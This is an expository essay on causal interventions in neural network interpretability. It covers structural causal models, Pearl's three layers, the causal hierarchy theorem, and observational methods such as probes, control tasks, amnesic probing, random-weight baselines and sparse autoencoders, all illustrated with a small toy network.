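# Types of causal intervention, from observation to counterfactuals, and what each reveals about a neural network

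## Causal models, and a neural network read as one

A causal intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system, made to learn what that part does. Such changes are a main tool of interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks have learned and how they compute it. A network's developers have every weight (the numbers that training adjusts) and can work out any output by arithmetic. Even so, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we do not understand how they work". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, all the low-level causal facts are already known. But a few billion multiplications explain nothing to a human reader, so researchers change the network while it runs and observe the effects. They can delete a component, overwrite its value with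 one from another run, or alter the rule that computes it. These operations answer different questions, even when the experiments look similar.

Small networks could be studied without causal methods. In 1986, the researchers who popularised backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, checked what their network had learned by looking at each weight and activation in turn, according to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024). Networks then became too large to inspect this way. The paper dates the first experiments that forced neurons on or off to 2017 and 2018, and the wider use of causal methods to 2020. The theory behind those methods is older and comes from philosophy, statistics and economics. Its central object is the structural causal model.

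### The parts of a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables, a rule that computes each one from others, and outside inputs that the model does not explain. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) uses a job-training programme as an example. One variable stands for a person's education and motivation, another for whether the person enrols, and a third for employment afterwards. Motivated people are more likely to enrol, and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol.

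A variable's *mechanism* is the rule that computes it from its direct causes, which are called its *parents*. In Geiger and colleagues' exact test, P is a parent of V if the other variables can be held at some setting where changing only P changes the value that V's mechanism returns. One such setting is enough, so P can be a parent of V and still make no difference in most circumstances. The *causal graph* has an arrow from each parent to each of its children. Variables whose values come from outside the model are *exogenous*, and the rest are *endogenous*. In the job-training model, the exogenous variables represent everything that nobody measured.

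A *solution* is an assignment of values to all the variables that satisfies every mechanism at once. If the graph has no loops, fixing the exogenous variables leaves exactly one solution, a standard result that appears in *Mathematical Explanations* (2024). A graph with loops can have no solution or more than one. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which X is 6 when Y is true and 0 otherwise, while Y is true when X is at most 5. No assignment satisfies both rules. If the second rule is instead "Y is true when X is above 5", there are two solutions.

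An intervention, in the general sense, changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. Its result is the solution of the altered model. If an official assigns training places by lottery, the lottery replaces the old enrolment rule, while the rule that determines employment from education, motivation and training is assumed to stay the same. Wang and colleagues call this assumption autonomy and note that it can fail with people, because a treatment may change how patients behave or report their symptoms in ways the model left out.

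(The word "mechanism" has a second use. Mueller and colleagues apply it to a whole causal chain from a cause to an effect. That larger thing is the mechanism *of a behaviour*, and it may run through thousands of mechanisms in the narrow sense.)

### A trained network fits the definition

A feedforward network, whose computation runs from input to output without loops, is literally a structural causal model. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one as three equations: H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂). X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are two hidden layers, and Y is the output. The variables are the activations, the numbers the network computes on its way from input to output. The weights are part of the mechanisms, not variables, because they determine what each function f does. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) gives a formal proof that feedforward networks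 have this form.

The exogenous variable is the input. In the job-training model the exogenous terms stand for unmeasured influences, whereas here the experimenter types them in.

Autonomy holds by construction, because the code for a layer applies the same weights to whatever numbers arrive, whether they came from the previous layer or from an experimenter. An intervention can still change the values that later layers compute. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model and found that a later attention layer then contributed more, making up for part of the loss. The later layer contributed more because its input had changed, while its mechanism stayed the same.

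McGrath and colleagues also clarify that describing a network as a causal model means describing its own computation. Whether the network has learned a causal model of the world, or can reason about causes, is a separate question.

### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and most of the experiments in this field use one. It takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. From then on every token position has a running vector, the *residual stream*. The stream does no processing of its own. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, the stream is a communication channel: each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Write h for the stream as it enters a block. An attention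 layer and then an MLP layer update it:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The stream at the end is therefore the starting vector plus the sum of everything that the layers have added. (These equations leave out a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each layer takes its input.)

An attention layer consists of several *attention heads* that work in parallel and whose outputs are summed. A head carries information from one position to another. For each position i, it compares a "query" vector at i with a "key" vector at every position j up to and including i. These comparisons give attention weights A_ij, which are positive and sum to one over j. The head also computes a value vector v_j at each position. It multiplies the weighted sum Σ_j A_ij v_j by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at i. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head takes information from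 is separable from what information it takes.

An *MLP layer* (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry and multiplies by a second matrix. A single entry in one of these activation vectors is a neuron. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into the *output probabilities* for the next token.

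Each position can depend only on itself and earlier positions, and each layer only on earlier layers. The causal graph therefore has no loops, and every prompt has exactly one solution. A forward pass, which runs the network once from input to output, computes that solution.

A forward pass contains no randomness. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports multiplying the same two large matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor and getting the same answer every time, down to the last bit. Chatbots give different replies to the same question mainly because, after each pass, a program draws the next token at random from the output probabilities. The random numbers used in that draw count as further exogenous variables, and a researcher can fix them by seeding the generator.

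Even with the random draw switched off, a user of a commercial service can see different outputs for the same prompt. A busy server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and Thinking Machines Lab showed that the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. Someone who runs the model privately can avoid this by using batches of a fixed shape.

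### A toy network

Nobody can follow a real transformer by hand, so a much smaller network will serve as the example. Its input x is 1, 2 or 3, and it has four other variables:

- a = x
- d = x
- m = 2a
- y = a × m

The output is y. The variable d is a copy of the input that feeds nothing. These are all the runs there are:

| x | a | d | m | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
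| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 |

The only exogenous variable is x. The parents of y are a and m. The variable a passes the test above because, with m held at 2, changing a from 1 to 2 changes y from 2 to 4. With m held at 0, y stays at 0 whatever the value of a, but one setting that shows a difference is enough. Someone who saw only inputs and outputs would correctly conclude that y = 2x², but would not know that a, m and d existed.

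The equation y = a × m uses multiplication so that m controls how much of a gets through. If m is 0, y is 0, and if m is 6, y is six times a. Engineers call this gating. An attention head does something similar, because position j contributes its attention weight times its value vector, and the network computes both factors from the input. Some designs add an explicit gate. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) analyses one that also multiplies each value vector by a number between 0 and 1. The likeness between attention and y = a × m is loose, since attention weights must sum to one and m can be any number. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) makes the same comparison between attention and gating in general.

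In the toy network, as in attention, the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. This is the property that matters for experiments. Because y is a product, adding 1 to a while holding m fixed adds 2 to y in the first run and 6 in the third. If y were a sum, the same change to a would add the same amount to y in every run. Normally m changes too, because it is computed from a, so a affects y both directly and through m.

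### Perfect access to variables of unclear meaning

A person either enrols in the training programme or does not, so nobody can see how the same person would have fared otherwise. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and medicine and economics face it routinely. Wang and colleagues describe the usual response, which is to estimate an average effect over many people instead of the effect on one person, using randomisation or assumptions about who chose to enrol.

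A neural network avoids this problem because a researcher can run a prompt, run it again with a single activation altered, and subtract one output from the other. McGrath and colleagues call the situation almost the opposite of most real-world causal analysis, because researchers know the model exactly, down to each parameter, can read every variable at once, and can run long chains of interventions quickly. Geiger and colleagues argue that claims about the inside of a network should therefore face stricter tests than claims about brains, economies or the weather.

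Choosing the variables is harder in a neural network, because a neuron doesn't come with a meaning attached, as "education" and "employment" do. Many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human observer, a property that Barez and colleagues, among others, call polysemanticity. Mueller and colleagues review alternatives to treating each neuron as a variable. A variable can be a whole layer, an attention head, or a group of neurons, though n neurons form 2ⁿ possible groups. It can also be a direction in the space of activations, which is a weighted combination of many neurons, but finding a good direction usually requires training an extra tool on top of the network.

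The arithmetic does not determine which variables to use. In the toy network, one could replace a and m with their sum s = a + m and their difference t = a − m. Then y = (s² − t²)/4, and all three runs give the same results as before. But changing s while leaving t alone changes both a and m, which is a different experiment from changing either one. The residual stream has this freedom on a large scale. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate it and adjust the matrices around it to match, without changing what the model does.

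An intervention can be exact and still teach very little if it acts on a poorly chosen variable. McGrath and colleagues treated whole layers as the variables because they had no better option, and conceded that this was probably too coarse. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to choose the variables, and this problem affects every type of intervention.

The types can be sorted in three ways, which are easy to confuse because the same experiment has a place in each. The first is by the question asked, following Judea Pearl's three layers: observation (what accompanies what), intervention (what would happen under a change) and counterfactual (what would have happened in this particular case). The second is by what replaces the mechanism, which can be a constant, a new rule or a modified version of the old rule. The third is by where the change acts, which can be on a variable in all its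 uses, on one direct use, or on its influence along one chain of uses.

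## Pearl's three layers: observation, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about a system into three layers: observation, intervention and counterfactuals. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) matches these to seeing, doing and imagining. A doctor who infers a disease from a symptom is relying on observation. Someone who wonders whether an aspirin would cure a headache is asking about an intervention. If they take the aspirin and the headache goes away, asking whether it would have gone away without the aspirin is a counterfactual question.

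### One model, three kinds of answer

The formal definitions add one ingredient to a structural causal model: a probability P(u) for each setting u of the exogenous variables. For a network, u is the input and P(u) is how often that input occurs. Write Y(u) for the value of Y in the solution for u, and Y_x(u) for its value after someone has replaced the mechanism of X by the constant x. Then:

- **Observation.** P(Y = y) is the sum of P(u) over every u for which Y(u) = y. The conditional probability P(y | x) is P(x, y) / P(x).
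- **Intervention.** P(y | do(x)) is the sum of P(u) over every u for which Y_x(u) = y.
- **Counterfactual.** P(Y_x = y, Z_w = z) is the sum of P(u) over every u for which both Y_x(u) = y and Z_w(u) = z.

In a counterfactual statement, the conditions x and w can conflict, such as "took the aspirin" and "did not take it". The most common form is P(Y_x = y | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. It equals P(Y_x = y, x′, y′) / P(x′, y′).

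All three sums use the same P(u) and the same mechanisms, so a single structural causal model determines the answers in every layer. Those answers can differ widely, as the toy network shows. Suppose the inputs 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, and consider the probability that y is 18 when d is 3. Among recorded runs it is 1, because d is 3 only when x is 3. Under do(d = 3) it is 1/3, because nothing depends on d and y is still 18 only when x is 3. For a run that gave d = 1 and y = 2, the probability that y would have been 18 had d been 3 is 0, because the input must have been 1 and y would have stayed at 2.

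With people, the three answers can lead to three different decisions. In the technical report behind their chapter, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) imagine patients who choose between a human doctor and an AI system. Of those who choose the AI, 90% survive, compared with 80% of those who choose the doctor. But because the two groups respond differently to treatment, about 89% would survive if everybody were sent to the AI, and about 94% if everybody were sent to the doctor. The third layer shows that each group would do better with the option it did not choose. About 98% of the patients who prefer the AI would survive under the doctor, and 85% of those who prefer the doctor would survive under the AI. Assigning patients that way would save 95% of them overall.

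Each layer contains the one below it. A second-layer statement is a third-layer statement with only one condition, and a first-layer statement is a second-layer statement whose intervention changes nothing. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) describes the moves down as projections. The projection from the third layer to the second discards all information about which outcomes go together across different experiments, and the projection from the second to the first discards every experiment except the empty one.

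Data from a lower layer generally cannot answer questions at a higher one. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's scheme, gives two examples. Sales records can show that people who buy toothpaste tend to buy floss, but not what would happen if the shop doubled its prices, since customers would react to the change. A drug trial cannot show how the treated patients would have fared without the drug, which is an instance of the fundamental problem of causal inference.

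### Two networks with identical recordings

The gap between the first two layers needs no randomness and no hidden causes. Take the toy network and build a twin that differs in a single rule, computing y as d × m instead of a × m. Since a and d are both copies of the input, the two networks produce the same values of every variable on every input. Now set d to 3 while the input is 1:

| Run | a | d | m | y |
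|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network, no intervention | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Twin, no intervention | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Toy network, do(d = 3) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Twin, do(d = 3) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Setting m to 6 at the same input gives y = 6 in both networks, so it doesn't distinguish them. Setting a to 3 does, because y is then 18 in the original and 6 in the twin. An experiment can distinguish the networks only if it makes a and d unequal, which no ordinary input does.

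More recordings would not help. A method that learns only from recordings receives the same data from both networks, so it must make the same prediction about do(d = 3) for both, and it will be wrong about at least one. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for models whose variables take two values. The bound comes from the two models that fit the recordings but disagree on the largest share of the permitted interventions. For any learning method, at least one model that fits the recordings will give it an expected error rate of at least half that share on those interventions. The bound depends on the recordings only through which combinations of parent values have appeared in them. If some combinations never occur, as a = 1 with d = 3 never does, the error can persist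 however long the recording continues.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard asked how often such gaps occur. Their causal hierarchy theorem answers this for loop-free models with finitely many endogenous variables, each with finitely many possible values. Two models over the same endogenous variables *agree at a layer* if exactly the same statements of that layer are true in both. For a given model, a higher layer *collapses* to a lower one if every model that agrees with the given model at the lower layer also agrees with it at the higher layer. If the second layer collapsed to the first, recordings alone would be enough to determine the result of every experiment.

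Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the layers "almost always" stay distinct, meaning that the models for which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero. To define this measure, they group all models that agree at the third layer, since such models agree on everything in the hierarchy. They encode each group as a point, a list of K numbers between 0 and 1. The points fill a convex region of K-dimensional space, and the measure is the Lebesgue measure, which is ordinary volume. A set of measure zero has no volume, just as a line drawn on a page has no area. If a model is drawn at random from this region, using any smooth probability distribution, the chance that it has a collapse is zero.

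The proof has two halves, one for each step of the hierarchy, and each half constructs a rival to a given model.

For the first step, the rival must match the given model on all recordings but differ from it under some intervention. If the variables in the given model depend on one another, we can build such a rival by cutting every link between them and making each variable depend directly on one shared exogenous variable. For the toy network, this gives a = x, d = x, m = 2x and y = 2x². The rival produces the same recordings as the original, but changing a, d or m does not affect y. Setting m to 0 at input 1 makes y zero in the original but leaves it at 2 in the rival.

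If the variables in the given model do not depend on one another, the rival model needs an extra dependence that does not show up in the recorded data. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a case in which treatment and recovery are two independent coin flips. The rival's recovery rule has an extra term that takes effect only under a combination of treatment and background conditions that never occurs without intervention, so all four combinations of treatment and recovery remain equally common. But if a doctor treats everyone, half the patients recover in the original model and three quarters in the rival.

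These constructions work for any model, so the second layer never collapses to the first. The "almost" in the theorem is needed only for the step from the second layer to the third, where the rival model must match every experiment as well as every recording. The proof takes two exogenous settings under which some variable would respond differently to an intervention, and swaps the two responses with a small probability. The swap moves outcomes from one case to another without changing how many there are of each, so each experiment on its own gives the same percentages as before. But it changes which outcomes belong to the same case, and third-layer statements depend on that. Two models can therefore predict the same results for every possible drug trial but give different answers about whether a particular patient died because of the drug.

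The construction fails when nothing in the model is random. Ibeling and Icard point out that in a fully deterministic model every experiment has one certain outcome, so the joint outcome of several experiments is the list of their separate outcomes, and the third layer collapses to the second. They also prove a companion theorem, using topology instead of volume, that models with such a collapse form a "meager" set. No statistical test could therefore verify that a system belongs to this set, even with unlimited data from every possible experiment.

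This exception matters for neural networks because a forward pass on a fixed prompt is deterministic, which places it among the theorem's measure-zero exceptions. We can see this from the code, without a statistical test. The theorem describes typical models in a very large class, and an engineered system need not be typical.

### What the theorem means for someone who has the weights

The theorem limits what anyone can infer about a higher layer from data at a lower one, unless they know the mechanisms. Bareinboim and colleagues remark that where scientists have worked out the mechanisms, as in parts of physics and molecular biology, they can "read off" any causal fact by calculation or simulation. A researcher with a network's weights can do the same. To find out whether y depends on a or on d, the researcher can look at the rule for y, or set d to 3 and run the network.

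The limit does apply to a researcher who has only saved activations and cannot run the model that produced them. Those activations are observational data, Pearl's first layer, no matter how large the dataset is or how many neurons it covers.

For one variable, the input, observational data is enough to answer interventional and counterfactual questions too. Nothing inside the network causes the prompt, so a prompt that a user happened to send leads to the same distribution of outputs as the same prompt sent on purpose. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, proves that the observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions of a language model's output are the same when the only condition is a change of prompt, if each token is treated as a truly random draw. He adds that the three still differ in meaning, since one is about what happened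 and another about what might have happened. The result does not extend to activations, which do have causes inside the network, and the twin shows that the three distributions can differ for them.

The problem of missing mechanisms returns when the question is about a concept rather than a neuron. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's representation of harmfulness causes it to refuse certain requests. The code doesn't define harmfulness, so the researcher has to define it as a function of the activations, and many different functions may agree on every prompt in the data set. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, consider a layer whose activations accurately predict refusal. The activations may cause the refusal, or earlier layers may encode another concept that affects both.

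An intervention could decide between these explanations, but only if the researcher knows which change to the activations changes only that concept. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near them. Likewise, if sentiment and topic always change together in a collection of texts, the variables a method recovers from those texts will not separate the two.

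Khanzadeh and colleagues produced this difficulty in a controlled setting. They made images of three handwritten digits in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit, so a network could get the right answer from either shape or hue. Plain convolutional networks (a standard design for images) trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. The researchers then edited single digits. The networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, the same rate at which hue-based labels differ from shape-based ones. The perfect scores on held-out images therefore did not show that the networks relied on shape.

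To find out what a network relied on, Khanzadeh and colleagues started with a list of candidate high-level descriptions of it. Their procedure picks an edit for which the remaining candidates' predictions differ, runs the network on the edited image, and discards the candidates whose predictions were wrong. It repeats this until no permitted edit could distinguish the remaining candidates, which took an average of 13.6 edits per image. If the correct description was on the original list, the remaining candidates then matched the network on all permitted interventions, to within a set tolerance.

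That proviso matters because, in some networks, every candidate description relied on an internal unit that the computation bypassed. The procedure could still certify claims about interventions on that unit, with no sign of a problem, but a further check with twenty random interventions refuted 69% of those certificates. For the mechanisms written in the code there is only one possibility, but people have to propose the candidates for concepts, so the guarantee depends on which ones they include.

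### A layer of questions is not a type of manipulation

The layers classify questions, not what an experimenter does to a network. Joshi and colleagues place four very different procedures in the second layer: rewriting the prompt, overwriting an activation, changing a feature (a direction or subspace that seems to correspond to a concept) and editing the weights. Overwriting an activation replaces a mechanism with a constant for a single run, while editing the weights changes the mechanism itself for every later run. Both belong to the second layer because they lead to questions about what would happen under a change.

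The same manipulation can help answer questions in different layers. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, overwriting activations across many prompts and measuring how the refusal rate changes answers a second-layer question. A third-layer question is which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt that it actually complied with. They argue that overwriting an activation is not enough to answer this, because a counterfactual also requires specifying what stays fixed. This objection is strongest when the output involved a random draw or when the variable is a concept. If the forward pass is deterministic and the prompt is known, the researcher only needs to hold the prompt fixed. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when overwriting activations in a transformer matches a true counterfactual.

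Even in the toy network, second-layer questions that sound alike have different answers. With the input at 1, y is normally 2. Setting a to 3 everywhere makes y 18, because a affects y both directly and through m. Setting a to 3 only in the rule for y, while the rule for m still uses the old value, makes y 6. Changing the rule for m from 2a to 4a makes y 4. All three experiments test how a contributes to y, and all three are interventional, so that label doesn't identify which one was run.

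The notation do(x) covers only the first of these, in which a constant replaces a variable's whole mechanism. Bareinboim and colleagues note that it cannot describe an intervention that assigns values at random, or one that depends on other variables, such as a treatment policy that adapts to the patient. Correa and Bareinboim have since developed a more general calculus for such cases. Interventions also differ in where they act. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, in *Causal inference with a graphical hierarchy of interventions*, arrange interventions in a hierarchy and show that different types go with different causal models, each with its own assumptions. A researcher may therefore need different assumptions to draw conclusions from two experiments in the same layer.

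## Observation: what recorded activations can show

In observational methods, a researcher runs a network on ordinary prompts, records the activations and looks for patterns in them, without changing anything in the run. Mueller and colleagues date the spread of such methods in deep learning to the years after 2012, when researchers began to share pre-trained models too large for the older technique of extracting rules from a network. Recordings cannot distinguish a network from a twin that differs in one rule, but some questions about a network don't require that distinction.

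### What each method computes

Activation logging is the simplest. The researcher records when a neuron or attention head is active and tabulates the inputs that go with it.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from recorded activations. Someone first labels the data, for instance with each word's part of speech. A linear probe then computes softmax(Ah + b) from the activation vector h at each word, and training adjusts A and b to match the predictions to the labels as closely as possible.

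The *logit lens* needs no training. It applies the network's own final matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer and lists the tokens that score highest. Joshi and colleagues group it with probes, because people use it to argue that a layer encodes something. But the logit lens also gives the result of an intervention. Since each layer only adds to the stream, its scores are the ones the network would output if all the later layers added zero.

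A *sparse autoencoder* looks for structure without labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild an activation vector x from a few entries in a long list of directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard version (leaving aside a constant) as

z = f(Wx + b), x̂ = Σ_j z_j d_j

where f sets most of the coefficients z_j to zero. Training minimises the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, so the autoencoder pays for reconstruction errors and also for every coefficient it uses. Each direction d_j, with its coefficient, is a *feature*. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 of them.

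Nobody can describe that many features by hand, so researchers give a language model the passages on which a feature was most active and ask for a description. To score the description, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, had a language model read it and then judge which of several passages correctly marked the words on which the feature was active. A high score means the description predicts when the feature is active. Testing whether the feature affects the output requires intervening on it.

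### What a probe's accuracy estimates

Suppose a probe g predicts a property c from h. Its accuracy on held-out data estimates the probability that g(h) = c for prompts like those in the test set. High accuracy means that at least one classifier of the chosen kind can recover c from this layer on similar text. The accuracy needs a baseline for comparison, usually the score from always guessing the most common label.

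This quantity does not include the network's output, so a property can be readable from the activations even if the network does not use it. In the toy network, a probe on d can predict y without error, although d has no outgoing connections.

A probe can also learn the property on its own instead of finding it in the network. A probe that can store three entries can reproduce any labelling of the three toy inputs from a, even a random one. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave a way to measure this in real networks. They probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates today's transformers, for 45 part-of-speech tags. Then they built a *control task* by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random tag and using that tag for every occurrence of the word. Because the tags are random, a probe can do well only by recognising each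 word and remembering its tag.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe could have memorised most of its answers, even though the two probes scored almost the same on the real tags. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered its score on the real tags (97.2%) and raised its selectivity to 16.6.

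Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe tagged words 0.6 points more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but it was 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may simply be easier to read from the first layer.

Control tasks have become a common check, used for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that these tasks are quite unlike language because the best possible model for one is a pure memoriser. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but its control tag never changes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the same probes read a randomly initialised network, so the score depends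 on the representation as well as on the probe. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing different probes on the same layer.

### Readable but unused

Control tasks cannot show whether a network uses the information a probe reads. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing the information and measuring the effect, an experiment that goes beyond pure observation.

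They studied BERT, a model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe was more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the resulting activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. Deleting directions does damage regardless of what information they contain, so for comparison they also deleted the same number of random directions. With nothing removed, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. The figures below are percentages.

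| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Words predicted after removal | Words predicted after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detected phrase boundaries accurately, yet removing that information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did far more harm than removing random directions. (Joshi and colleagues mistakenly cite this experiment as showing that part-of-speech removal had minimal effect on BERT.) Probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal, though only six properties were tested.

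The finding about phrase boundaries applies only to BERT's last step, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the information. It also comes from runs in which the input included the word BERT was predicting. When they hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered BERT's score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than removing random directions did.

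### Random networks as a baseline

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Because they had not corrected for multiple comparisons, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) check for similar false positives in neural networks by running an analysis on both a trained network and copies with random weights. If a probe does just as well on the random copies, its accuracy is not evidence of anything the network learned.

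Their test trains a probe on the real network and one on each of B random networks. The p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1), where k is the number of random networks whose probe does at least as well as the real one. They used B = 100 in three experiments:

- **Sentiment of film reviews, BERT.** Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies.
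- **Parts of speech, BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the random copies.
- **Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia-160m.** Here they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the layers above. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and about 38% was still readable after the last random layer. The trained network's final layers did clearly better than that.

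Random layers score this well because the words already carry much of the information, and random processing preserves it. Méloux and colleagues stress that the network's own contribution to the part-of-speech result is only the increase over the random baseline, and that the other layers may still contain the information. The sentiment result is also weaker than it sounds, because it rests on 1,000 sentences. The later layers did show a growing advantage, which a larger sample might have confirmed.

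Heap and colleagues ran a similar comparison with sparse autoencoders, training them on activations from Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and from versions of the same models with random weights. In the larger models, automatic descriptions of the features scored about as well for the random versions as for the trained ones. The scores fell to near chance when they fed a trained model random noise in place of its token embeddings, so the method does not give high scores to every set of features.

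In a random network, the autoencoder seems to detect mostly individual words. One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model had its strongest activations on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Its automatic description begins "Nouns denoting people who train others". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens, and found that the spread grew from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. They argue that an average description score cannot show that autoencoders learn something from trained networks, but they do not conclude that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

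Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the network unchanged. On Gemma-2-2B, autoencoders with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72. In the mildest version, each direction starts at random and can move as long as its cosine similarity to the starting point stays at or above 0.8, so training can still contribute a component up to 0.6 times the direction's length.

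Their synthetic experiment is stronger evidence because they knew which directions had generated the activations. They used 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its features don't match the ones that generated them.

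### Gradient attribution, a boundary case

Gradient attribution measures how sensitive an output is to each part of the input by computing the derivative of the output with respect to every input number. A saliency map displays the results. Joshi and colleagues class the method as associational, on the grounds that nobody intervenes on the process that generates the data and that the result describes one input under the analyst's choice of baseline and parameterisation. But they also define what it estimates as "the rate of change of output under input perturbations", and a perturbation is an intervention. The derivative is the limit of (f(x + ε) − f(x))/ε as ε shrinks to zero, which is the effect of a small change to the input divided by the size of that change. Méloux and colleagues instead place attribution under counterfactual queries.

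The toy network supports the interventional reading of the gradient, if its rules are extended to all numbers. At input 1, the derivative of y with respect to d is 0 in the toy network and 2 in its twin, where y = d × m. Computing the gradient requires the rules themselves, so it can distinguish the two networks, which recordings cannot do. For gradients with respect to the input, the choice between "observational" and "interventional" matters less, because seeing a prompt and setting it are equivalent. Even then, a language model's gradient describes the effect of nudging embedding vectors to values that match no actual token, so recordings of ordinary prompts would not show it.

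Joshi and colleagues make a stronger case about what people conclude from gradients. As a function of the input x, the toy output y is 2x², which has slope 4 at x = 1. Extending that slope to x = 3 predicts a rise of 8, but y rises by 16. A gradient gives the effect of an infinitesimal intervention at one input, so a researcher who wants to know the effect of a larger change has to make that change. Some attribution methods do this. LIME, which Joshi and colleagues put in the same associational class, runs the network on deliberately altered inputs and fits a simple model to the results.

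### Where recordings are enough

Observation takes little compute. Researchers can train any number of probes on one set of saved activations, and Méloux and colleagues point out that some random baselines need no more than a single forward pass. They also exempt exploratory work from their requirements, because its purpose is to produce hypotheses for later tests. For example, if a probe finds a property in layer 12, the next experiment can start with that layer.

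A probe can be useful for prediction even if the network doesn't use the property it detects. A company that wants to flag messages containing personal information, for example, needs a probe that flags the right messages. Méloux and colleagues cite one such deployment at the Japanese firm Rakuten, which used probes built on autoencoder features.

This works while the data resemble the training data. Joshi and colleagues cite Lovering and colleagues (2021) on ordinary probes and Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) on autoencoder-based ones as evidence that probes fail when the data change. They attribute the autoencoder failure to training data that did not determine which features should carry over. The toy network has the same problem. A probe for x can read a, d, or their average with perfect accuracy, so the training data do not favour any of the three. If something then sets d to 3 while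 the input is 1, the three probes return 1, 3 and 2.

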